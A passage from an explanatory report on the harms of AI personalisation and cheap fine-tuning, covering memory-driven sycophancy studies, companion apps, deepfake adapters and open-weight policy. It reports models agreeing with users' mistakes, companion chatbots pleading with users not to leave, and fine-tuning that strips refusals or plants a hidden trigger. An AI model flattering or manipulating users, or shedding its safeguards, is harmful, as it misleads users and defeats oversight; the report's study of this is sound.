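Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how real conversations affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot for everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile that software had produced from those conversations.

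| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 pp | +45 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 pp | +33 pp |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 pp | +16 pp |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 pp | Not significant |

Gemini excused the user in roughly three out of four dilemmas when given a user profile. The Llama results are less reliable because long contexts often made that model produce gibberish, which the researchers had to discard.

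Several details suggest that the models had not learned what each student wanted to hear. The dilemmas did not come from the students' own lives. In the two models the researchers checked, a better grasp of a student's personality was not associated with significantly more agreement. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 to 15 points in three models. Unlike the raw conversations, the profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. A provider could easily test that by keeping the profile and rewording the instruction.

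Bhattacharjee and colleagues had better controls and found a smaller effect. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written as if by a particular invented person and meant to draw the model's agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the content of the profile did matter in this test. A long conversation about mathematics and science slightly lowered agreement. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points.

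Both tests found an effect in the same direction, but they point to different causes. The 45-point figure is based on only ten dilemmas of a single type, so the Meta average of 7 points is probably a better guide to the effect of a short profile across many kinds of question. Even that average comes from messages designed to elicit agreement from a model.

### How memory keeps the mistake and loses the correction

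Suppose a user says it is fine to read a partner's messages if you suspect an affair, and the assistant explains why it isn't. A memory system may store only the user's opinion, so weeks later the model receives it without the assistant's argument against it.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how often this happens. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and morals, they generated a conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then put the original question to a model that had either the full conversation or what a commercial memory system had extracted from it. Their main measure was the share of questions that the model had answered correctly without context but now answered with the user's mistake.

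On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 adopted the mistake 5.7 per cent of the time when given the full conversation. The rate was 41.2 per cent with memories from Mem0, the framework described in the first section, and 34.3 and 18.1 per cent with two rival systems, MemOS and Zep. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories per question, about 47 tokens, so very little text was enough to change the answer. On science and medicine, the rates were far lower, at 1.1 per cent with the full conversation and no more than 3.7 per cent with any memory system, presumably because models are harder to sway on facts than on moral judgements.

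To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues varied the text and the way the prompt introduced it. With a neutral introduction, the model adopted the user's mistake on 12.6 per cent of moral questions when given the full conversation and 27.7 per cent when given the extracted memories. Presenting the full conversation as a set of memories raised the rate for the full conversation to 21.4 per cent. Extraction therefore has the largest effect, but a good part of the rise comes from telling the model that something is a memory.

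The systems also differ in what they store. With Zep, the rate was 15.7 per cent when the assistant had challenged the user in the original conversation, and 24.8 per cent when it had been supportive. With Mem0, the assistant's response made almost no difference (42.1 and 43.7 per cent), but the rate fell to 6.9 per cent if the user had accepted the correction. Mem0 stores what the user ends up believing. This helps when the user is right and the model wrong, and in those cases Mem0 moved the model to the correct answer on 87 per cent of moral questions.

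Software generated all these conversations, and each moral question had only two possible answers, one of which most people reject. Real disagreements are usually less clear-cut, and a user would expect an assistant to remember her considered view on a contested question.

### Answers that leave out useful options

An assistant can also fail its user by leaving out useful options. For example, a man in his sixties who asks how to meet people in a new town might hear about walking groups but not about a climbing wall he would have enjoyed.

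*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* describes PRISK, a test of this and two other side effects. The researchers ran 13 models with a user profile, with retrieved memories, with both and with neither, to show how much each part contributes. The table averages the 13 models' published scores. In every row, 100 is the best possible score.

| What the test scores | Neither | Memory | Profile | Both |
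|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Including options useful to the person | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

With the profile and memory both on, the scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. The profile caused most of each drop, and adding memory made little further difference.

To measure narrowing, the researchers gave models 100 open-ended requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented people and pooled the suggestions for each request. A language model then marked which suggestions would be useful to each person. In one published example, the pool held 39 suggestions, 16 of them useful to the person. The personalised answers contained 12 of the 39 suggestions (31 per cent), including seven of the 16 useful ones (44 per cent). The answers without a profile contained 19 suggestions. The suggestions a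 model left out varied with traits such as gender, age and health, and the omissions sometimes followed stereotypes.

These numbers make personalisation look worse than it is. A model without a profile cannot mention irrelevant details from one, so the perfect score in the first row was guaranteed. The user may also want a shorter list, since choosing for her is part of the service. The measure counts a missing option as a loss however good the remaining ones are, and it does not capture whether a person would have chosen the climbing wall. But human annotators accepted the model's choice of useful options about 84 per cent of the time, so the omissions are real, although it is uncertain how much they matter to users.

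The same reservation applies to *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), which found that adding memory lowered models' scores by 26 to 61 per cent on a test of irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. A possible cause is that the models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after allowing for length. The memory systems also tended to return memories even when none were relevant. The more elaborate systems generally did worse than simple retrieval.

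### From narrower answers to polarisation

Polarisation means that people's opinions move apart, and none of these tests measured opinions. The result most suggestive of polarisation comes from PRISK, where reversing a preference in the user profile, for example from favouring A to favouring B, flipped 94.8 per cent of the responses to the opposite side. Two people with opposed views could therefore ask the same assistant the same question and each get support.

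In that test, the profile stated the relevant preference outright, but real conversation histories are less explicit. Jain and colleagues had their students rate explanations of ten political topics, such as taxes and immigration. Access to a student's conversations brought the explanations significantly closer to the student's politics only when the model had guessed those politics well. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one raised the ratings by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

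An assistant could polarise its users if they asked it about politics, it knew their views and leaned towards them, and its answers strengthened those views. The British experiments on persuasion make the last step believable, since they show that a conversation with a model can shift opinions by several points. But the models in those experiments argued for a set position, with as many facts as they could find. Someone who hears her own opinion repeated may keep it without holding it more strongly. Jain and colleagues cite one relevant experiment on people, in which Sharma and colleagues found that users searched for political information more selectively with a language model. That experiment tested the chat format, not memory. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but its effect on people has not yet been measured.

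### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps have a more direct reason to please, since they depend on people coming back. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had GPT play a person chatting on six such apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These included implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as though the user had not said goodbye.

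The discussion of manipulation treated the pleading companion as a hard case, and here researchers found it in products on sale. The experiment also shows that the tactics depend little on personalisation, because the apps had almost no information about the user after four exchanges. A companion with months of memory might be able to choose the plea that would work on a particular user, but the experiment did not test that. The transcripts also don't show whether the companies wanted their characters to behave this way, or whether the characters learned it from fiction or from training that rewards longer chats.

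Users want companions to remember them, within limits. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed users of companion apps about memory, eight of them in detail. One liked being asked whether the jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried yet. Others complained of memories that were accurate but badly timed. One companion asked a woman who was happily singing karaoke whether she was okay, because she had been low two days before. Another companion kept reminding a user not to have cold drinks after she had said she wanted one. Eight detailed interviews are too few to show how common such complaints are, but better memory alone would not fix these ones, because the memories were already accurate.

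### Five days of advice from a chatbot

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few controlled trials of personalisation over several days, run by Google DeepMind. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The control group's chatbot had no memory. The second group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, and the third group's received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire. People with personalised chatbots rated them as knowing them much better than the control group rated theirs.

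| Outcome | Over the five days | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose | None found |
| Perceived competence and usefulness | Rose | None found |
| Self-rated depth of conversations | Rose | None found |
| Personal details shared, by count | Rose | Rose faster with memory |
| Willingness to take advice | Rose | Lower at first in both personalised groups |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Measured once | None found |
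| Accepting plausible suggestions | Measured once | Higher with memory |
| Comfort asking human experts | Fell in the control and memory groups | Higher with questionnaire |
| Approval of seeking advice from chatbots | Rose | Lower in both personalised groups |
| Approval of seeking care from chatbots | Rose | Lower with memory |
| Regret, creepiness, liking, belief in oneself | No common trend reported | None found |

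Most of the changes occurred in every group. Closeness rose by about 0.15 of a point per session whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the person. Several of the differences between groups ran against the usual fear about personalisation, since people with personalised chatbots were less ready to take advice at the start and less approving of asking chatbots for it at the end. The memory group's lower initial readiness to take advice cannot come from memory, because the chatbot had none on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues point instead to the instructions on how to personalise, where Jain and colleagues also looked for the cause of extra agreement.

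Two results do fit the concern. The rate at which the memory group shared personal details grew faster, though participants did not rate their conversations as more intimate, and the group accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a final task. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, and the trial measured so many outcomes that a few would reach statistical significance by chance.

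The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot prove that repeated use caused the changes the groups shared. Participants were paid to use the chatbot on five consecutive days, and people may grow fonder of anything under those conditions. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 of a standard deviation, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also instructed the model not to heighten emotions, which it had sometimes done in a pilot, so it poorly represents companion chatbots that plead with users to stay.

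Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025) that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user and, secondarily, whether it could see past chats. Relationship-seeking affected some measures of attachment. Access to past chats did not affect how appealing people found the chatbot or their social and emotional health, but it did make them more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool and to think of AI as conscious. How an assistant behaves towards its user seems to matter more for attachment than how much it remembers.

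### Why tests on models and trials on people disagree

Tests on models find that a profile or memory can raise sycophancy by anything from a few points to 40 or more, while trials on people find small or mixed effects. The results differ partly because the tests score the models' answers, while the trials use people's reports of how they feel. The DeepMind trial did not measure how often the chatbot agreed when it should not have.

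The tests also cover only cases where agreeing is wrong, and these may be uncommon. If one reply in 20 concerns a claim that needs correcting, and a profile raises inappropriate agreement with such claims by seven percentage points, the profile causes inappropriate agreement in 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0035 of all replies, or about one in 286. Somebody who receives 50 replies over five days has roughly a one in six chance of seeing any of these errors. At ten replies a day for a year, she would see about 13. An effect of that size would not show up in a short trial, but it could still matter if one of the 13 replies concerned a medicine or a divorce.

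Other experiments on people suggest that sycophancy itself does harm. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues. In the first, sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act generously in conflicts. In the second, longer exposure to sycophancy left people less satisfied with human contact. It is still untested whether memory adds enough sycophancy to make such effects noticeably worse. A trial could settle this by switching memory on or off for people who bring real quarrels to an assistant, then asking the other party how things went.

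Results also differ between the model tests. In the Meta test, some Claude models almost never agreed inappropriately. In PRISK, adding a profile cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for resistance to sycophancy from 49 to about 1 out of 100. The PRISK score compares each personalised answer with a general one and counts drift towards the user's preferences, so it may penalise adaptation that Bhattacharjee and colleagues would accept. So far, there is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

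### Remedies that researchers have tried

The simplest remedy is to have the model consider whether a memory is relevant before using it. In PRISK, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details from 16 to 91. It helped much less with the other problems. GPT-5.4-mini's resistance to sycophancy rose from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information, and its share of useful options rose only from 39 to 45 per cent. A model can easily avoid mentioning someone's job, but the profile still affects what it recommends.

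Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. The stronger ones improved scores on their test by up to 20 per cent but made the models up to 8.5 per cent worse at recalling what users had told them. Guo and colleagues wrote a more detailed procedure that checks, among other things, whether a memory is still true and whether the user has closed the subject. It can also have the companion use a memory without mentioning it, or ask the user before using it. Two language models preferred the resulting replies by net margins of 15 and 23 points, though for GPT and Claude the gain could be due to chance, and no users have judged the replies.

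Changing what the system stores looks more promising. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and checked each against a separate test of recall.

| Change | Adopted the user's mistake on moral questions | Correct on recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extracting from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
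| Summaries in place of extracted facts | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries cut the rate by more than two thirds without reducing recall. This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, who worked on memories after extraction, when the assistant's side of the conversation might already have been lost. However, nothing reconciles old summaries with new ones, so contradictions would build up over the years. Extracting memories from the assistant's messages typically recorded the user's belief and its correction together, as if the user held a single conflicting opinion.

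Training against agreement has been studied less. In the marking-scheme experiment, schemes that stressed the opposite of values such as supportiveness reduced inappropriate agreement only slightly, from 37.9 per cent under a neutral scheme to 36.9 per cent, but they did not target sycophancy, and the model was tiny by current standards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest auditing and reweighting human ratings so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated in cases that call for correction, but they did not test this. Whatever their developers did, GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus became almost no more sycophantic in two of the tests, which suggests that personalisation does not have to increase sycophancy.

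Several of the users Guo and colleagues interviewed asked for editable memory, and ChatGPT already lets people correct its summary of them. The effect of editable memory on sycophancy is largely unknown. Sycophancy fell sharply when a simulated user took back a mistake, which implies that correcting an entry would help a great deal. But if an entry records a false belief that the user still holds, she will find it accurate and have no reason to change it.

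## Cheap fine-tuning: lost safeguards and copied likenesses

Unlike a memory of one user, fine-tuning changes how a model behaves for everyone who uses that version. A hospital might fine-tune a model on a few hundred of its own notes to teach it the staff's abbreviations, and speakers of a small language might do the same with the few texts they have. Neither could afford to train a model from scratch, but they don't need to. Pretraining has already covered a good deal of medicine and of how languages work, so the examples need only supply what is missing.

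Abusers benefit for the same reason. An image model can already produce bodies, rooms and daylight, so someone who wants fake pictures of a neighbour only has to supply photos of her face. A chatbot's pretraining text usually includes material about fraud and weapons. The main obstacle to extracting it is the chatbot's later training to refuse such requests, and fine-tuning on a few examples can undo much of that training.

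### Why refusals are a thin layer

Developers don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests until after pretraining. This training changes how the model responds to those requests but removes little of what it learned earlier.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined two small open-weight models and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of their answers. Versions without safety training gave harmful answers to 69 and 85 per cent of 330 harmful requests, but to only about 2 and 1 per cent when the researchers made them begin every answer with a short apology and refusal. In ordinary writing, people who apologise and decline seldom go on to help, so a model that has learned to continue text will usually complete the refusal.

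If a model's safety depends so heavily on the opening words of its answer, a small change to the weights can remove it. The researchers fine-tuned one of the models on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after six small updates. They also trained a model to switch back to refusing partway through a harmful answer. This made it more robust against several kinds of attack, which supports their explanation.

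*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that the evidence fits particular models, but points out that finding a refusal mechanism in one place doesn't prove that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. A model may also behave well because of what it learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning might not remove that as easily.

### Ten examples and twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration a year earlier, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds the examples had not covered, even though developers had used thousands or millions of examples to teach it to refuse.

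The team also fine-tuned models on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, which weakened refusals too, though less. This is possibly because such collections train a model to always be helpful, or because new training overwrites some of the old. People with no bad intentions can therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A firm that adapts a chatbot for school pupils, to use the researchers' example, may assume that the original safeguards still work and never check them.

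Later work complicates this second finding. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. The two larger models ended about as safe as they had started, the smallest ended less safe, and the fourth, which had started out rather unsafe, ended safer.

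Some of the apparent damage was also a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the software that judged the answers often labelled these useless replies unsafe. A researcher who relied on that software would wrongly conclude that the training had made the model dangerous.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited fine-tuned models that other people had published. Eight relatives of a small Llama model scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's safety-trained version. One of the eight was the original model from before that training, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. Another was six points safer than Meta's version. A second family, based on Alibaba's Qwen, showed no average loss of safety. The sample was small and included models that their makers had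 deliberately made unsafe, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning does harm.

On this evidence, harmless fine-tuning often does no lasting damage to a model's safeguards, but it is still a reason to test the finished model. An attacker who wants to remove the safeguards poses a greater risk, because they can keep trying until something works.

### Open weights and hosted services in 2026

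Safeguards are still easy to remove from open-weight models. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of these models, including several with special defences, and every one lost its safeguards to at least one attack while keeping most of its ability. The cost was already low in 2023, when Lermen and colleagues used an adapter and less than $200 of computing to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights (cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

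Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes expensive hardware and skill, which limits the risk of misuse mostly to well-resourced groups. This offers some protection against misuse that requires the best model available, but less against fake images and routine fraud, where a small model is often good enough.

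A developer that keeps its weights private can still sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model and runs it for the customer on its own computers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5 among the models that can be fine-tuned this way. The developer can inspect the data, test the new version, monitor how customers use it and withdraw it, but it can do none of these things once it has released a model's weights openly.

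Those powers help only if the developer uses them well. The ten-example experiment used a hosted service, and other teams have since removed the safeguards of closed models in the same way. But the published attacks mostly concern older models, and a company can tighten its checks without announcing it, so these results are a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed now.

### Adapters that imitate real people

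People often fine-tune image models to add something the model lacks, such as a particular person's face. The result is usually an adapter, a small file that anyone with the same base model can download and use. The person whose likeness it copies has rarely consented.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted these models on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By December 2024, the site held 34,439 tagged "Celebrity", which in practice meant they imitated an identifiable person. Four in five were adapters. Users had downloaded the tagged models 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average.

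Researchers labelled by hand 2,083 models that imitated real people, mostly from Civitai and some from Hugging Face, and found that 96 per cent depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted women. Not everyone with the "Celebrity" tag was famous, and one woman had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Some of the popular likeness models were trained on about 200 pictures, but many creators reported using as few as 20. According to one online tutorial, an adapter could be finished in 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from creators and tutorials. For ethical reasons they made no images, so they could not check whether 15 minutes is enough for a convincing result.

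They also could not see what people did with the downloads. About 14 per cent of the models had the tag "sexy", while only 0.2 per cent had "nude". The second figure is probably low because of Civitai's rules. At the time, the site banned sexual pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so a creator could comply by choosing a non-sexual sample image. Some creators still hinted in their descriptions that the model worked well for nudity.

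Some of this work is done to order. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined requests in which Civitai users offered rewards for content. Most were for adapters, which the buyer can reuse without limit, and some of these adapters were meant to imitate real people.

### Three counts that measure different things

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026, *Monet*) searched eight sites for image models whose own descriptions advertised a harmful use. They found 23,947 by May 2026, of which 22,806 were adapters. The most popular had more than 19 million downloads.

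The study defines harmful broadly, as anything that at least one of seven large sites forbids or restricts. This includes a lot of legal pornography and thousands of models that copy cartoon characters. Only 935 of the models imitated real people. The most disturbing finding is that a further 1,105, a small share of the total, advertised sexual content involving minors.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied images from 41 days of posts on a section of the anonymous message board 4chan where users ask each other for sexual fakes.

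| Researchers | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models with the tag "Celebrity" on Civitai, to December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Wang and colleagues | Image models on eight sites that advertised a forbidden or restricted use, to May 2026 | 23,947, including 935 that imitate real people |
| Cui and colleagues | Sexual fakes on one message board, January to March 2026 | 24,105 |

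Civitai's ban on models imitating real people in May 2025 must account for some of the difference between the first two rows, but the two studies also found models in different ways. Hawkins and colleagues used a tag that creators had applied themselves. Wang and colleagues searched for ten words per type of harm, and would have missed any model whose creator gave only a person's name, so the rows don't show that models imitating real people have almost disappeared.

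### From twenty pictures to one

Celebrities used to be the easiest targets because so many pictures of them were available. On the message board, 55.8 per cent of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. The real rise is probably smaller, because the earlier research covered a site that allowed only celebrities, and the software used to separate the two groups was right 88 per cent of the time in a test. Even so, ordinary people now make up a large share of the victims in at least one active community.

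The likely reason is that a single photograph can now be enough, because newer systems take the picture as part of the request and nobody has to train an adapter for the person in it. Adapters still matter to this community, which shared 864 made for sexual images of a particular person. Of these, 98.6 per cent depicted famous women. Banning adapters of real people therefore mainly protects famous people and does little for a schoolgirl whose classmate has one picture of her.

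Children are among the victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery and has it removed, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. These figures include only videos the charity's analysts found, but better searching alone could hardly explain such a large rise.

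Copying a voice takes even less material. In 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that imitates a speaker from a three-second recording. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Voice Engine needed 15 seconds, and held back a general release because of the risk of misuse. Like the newer image systems, both systems use the recording as an input, without changing the model's weights. Other companies sold voice cloning to the public. When Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, examined six such products in 2025, four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned.

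The same technology can give a patient who is losing her speech a synthetic version of her own voice. She benefits if it needs only a short recording, since she may have few good ones, but a fraudster may then be able to copy someone's voice from a voicemail greeting. A consent check, such as asking the speaker to read a random sentence aloud, would stop many impostors and be little trouble for a patient who can still speak. It would exclude a patient who can't, unless the company found another way to verify her.

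### Screening the training data

The most obvious defence against harmful fine-tuning on a hosted service is for the developer to screen the uploaded examples and reject harmful ones. This should stop careless abusers, but checking examples individually cannot catch damage that appears only after training. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and fine-tuning on them still made both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama model comply with almost any request.

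Testing the finished model is a sensible addition because it can detect the damage directly. It isn't foolproof either, since a customer could train a model to behave well until it receives a secret signal. The developer can also monitor the model's outputs in use, which is probably the developer's greatest advantage over anyone who releases weights.

A safety patch may be enough for honest customers, but an abuser would leave it off. Han and Takahashi made one small patch for each family of models and applied it to the family's fine-tuned versions without more training. On the Llama models, it raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss from fine-tuning. The patches sometimes made models refuse harmless requests or perform worse, particularly in the Qwen family.

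### Training models to resist tampering

Open-weight developers cannot screen anything, so some researchers try to train models that are hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Teams that propose such methods often report that their models withstand thousands of training steps or more. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the best of these models last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

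That is much better than the six steps that broke an ordinary model, although the experiments are not directly comparable. Running several hundred steps on a small model still costs little. A defence like this might deter someone acting on impulse, but only one person has to succeed, because a model stripped of its safeguards can be copied as freely as the original.

The gap between the two sets of results is also a reason to have little confidence in a claim of tamper resistance until someone other than the defence's inventor has tried to break the model. Inventors test against the attacks they have thought of.

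### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A developer can also remove dangerous texts before pretraining, leaving less knowledge for an attacker to recover. In principle this is more robust than teaching the model to refuse, because an attacker would have to add the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later, though the model may lose useful abilities. The Singapore Consensus also treats carefully selecting training data as a leading method.

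A recent retest weakens the case for filtering training data. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the best-known filtered model, whose developers had removed texts about dangerous biology from its training data. They found that its advantage over an unfiltered twin could disappear or even reverse after easily made changes that left both models' answers the same. The retest covered only one pair of models, one subject and a short period of training, so filtering may still help elsewhere. But slow recovery of the knowledge in a single test does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

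Filtering training data also works much better for some harms than for others. Advanced knowledge about pathogens is rare, and a developer can remove much of it without affecting most users. But a model can learn to write fraudulent letters from the same text that teaches it to write honest ones. Sexual fakes combine a face with a body, and a model can learn to generate the body after its initial training. The developers of a widely used open video model said they had removed inappropriate material from its training data, yet Cui and colleagues traced two-thirds of the sexual videos they collected to that model.

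### Rules on hosting sites

Most people get adapters from a few large sites, so those sites can make them harder to find. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. Wang and colleagues found that somebody copied a large number of its harmful models the next day to an archive with no published content rules. Creators kept adding harmful models to Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

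In May, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how deepfake makers then organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and upload them to Hugging Face.

Estimates of how many banned models survive in archives depend on where researchers look. In the wider census, about 12 per cent of the harmful models were still available through archives after a ban on their original site. Of the sexual models that people shared on the message board through one archive, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original site at least once. The second figure is higher partly because people who want a banned model have a reason to share an archive link.

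The rules still have some use. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from the main sites a significant barrier for casual abusers, who may be numerous. The supply also depends on few people. One user had uploaded 975 of Civitai's celebrity models, and 424 accounts had stored the 3,820 archived files that Wang and colleagues traced on Hugging Face. Closing those accounts, and sharing records of banned files between sites so that copies are easy to recognise, would probably achieve more than each site deleting models on its own. Determined users would still have the copies on their own computers.

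### The case for open weights

If developers stopped releasing open-weight models because nobody can reliably secure them, this would mainly hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The hospital in the earlier example can run an open model on its own machines, so its patients' notes never leave the building. With a hosted service, it would have to send those notes to another company.

Speakers of small languages have a similar interest. A company may see no profit in serving 50,000 people, but with open weights those speakers can adapt a model themselves and keep using it even if the company loses interest. Bengio and colleagues add that, without such access, poorer regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits. Open models also let small firms build products without paying for pretraining, and they put competitive pressure on the few companies that sell the best closed models.

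Researchers need the weights as well. Much of the evidence in this section, including the finding that refusals depend on the first few words of a response, comes from experiments that can't be run through a chat window. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model, as Rosati and colleagues did for filtering.

Tse and colleagues set out these benefits at length in a framework partly produced by Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusion. They are nevertheless frank that a developer cannot see who is misusing such a model, make anyone install a correction, or take the model back. Anyone with the weights can also remove the marks that identify AI-made images. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse a release, which is a reason to be more careful with the first decision.

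### What an adapted model adds

Criminals' use of open models doesn't prove that releasing the models made things worse, since the criminals might have managed just as well with something else. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

Cheap fine-tuning has made the misuse of people's likenesses a much larger risk. People made sexual fakes with photo editors and face-swapping software long before generative AI, but this took skill, and skilled people mostly chose celebrities. Cheap adapters let many more people make such fakes, and systems that need only one photograph let them target almost anyone they know. The shift in victims from celebrities towards private individuals is hard to explain any other way.

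It is less clear how much of this comes from the adapters and how much from the open models beneath them. Wang and colleagues asked 170 adapted models and 18 base models for harmful images, and had software rate the results from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, and the adapted ones averaged between 3.4 and 3.5 on the type of harm they advertised. The increase is modest, presumably because the base models had few safeguards to lose. However, the test used general requests and did not measure how well an adapter copies a particular face, which is the ability it adds for an abuser targeting a specific person.

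Closed systems can cause the same harm if their owners permit it. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that users of Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Restricting open weights would not have prevented that. But xAI could change Grok for everybody at once, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

With text, a model stripped of its refusals has less of an advantage over a closed chatbot. A closed chatbot will write a polite letter asking for payment, and often cannot tell that the invoice is false. Removing refusals therefore adds little when each request looks innocent. It helps a criminal more when the request reveals the purpose, as with threats or instructions for a weapon, and when the criminal wants to send thousands of messages without a company watching.

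To assess the most dangerous knowledge, developers compare a new model with those already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other companies' open models did about as well, so by this standard the release added little to what was already available.

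The problem with that argument is that every developer can use it in turn. If each of ten releases adds 3 per cent to the risk left by the one before, the total risk rises by 34 per cent (1.03^10 = 1.34), although no single release looks alarming. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. One answer would be to compare each new model with a baseline from a fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals, to show the cumulative increase.

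In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government prepare to monitor the risks and act if they grew. That position was reasonable for the models of the time, but it depends on someone producing the evidence. The most relevant test is to fine-tune a model for harm before releasing it and measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high risk. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) had identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test.

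## Personalised fraud and political influence at scale

Spammers have long sent identical messages in bulk for almost nothing, and generative AI has now made personalised bulk fraud cheap too. A fraudster can write one convincing letter himself, but writing ten thousand, each based on research into its reader, used to take a large staff. Scale here means a fall in the cost per target, as software takes over work that once needed a person for every victim.

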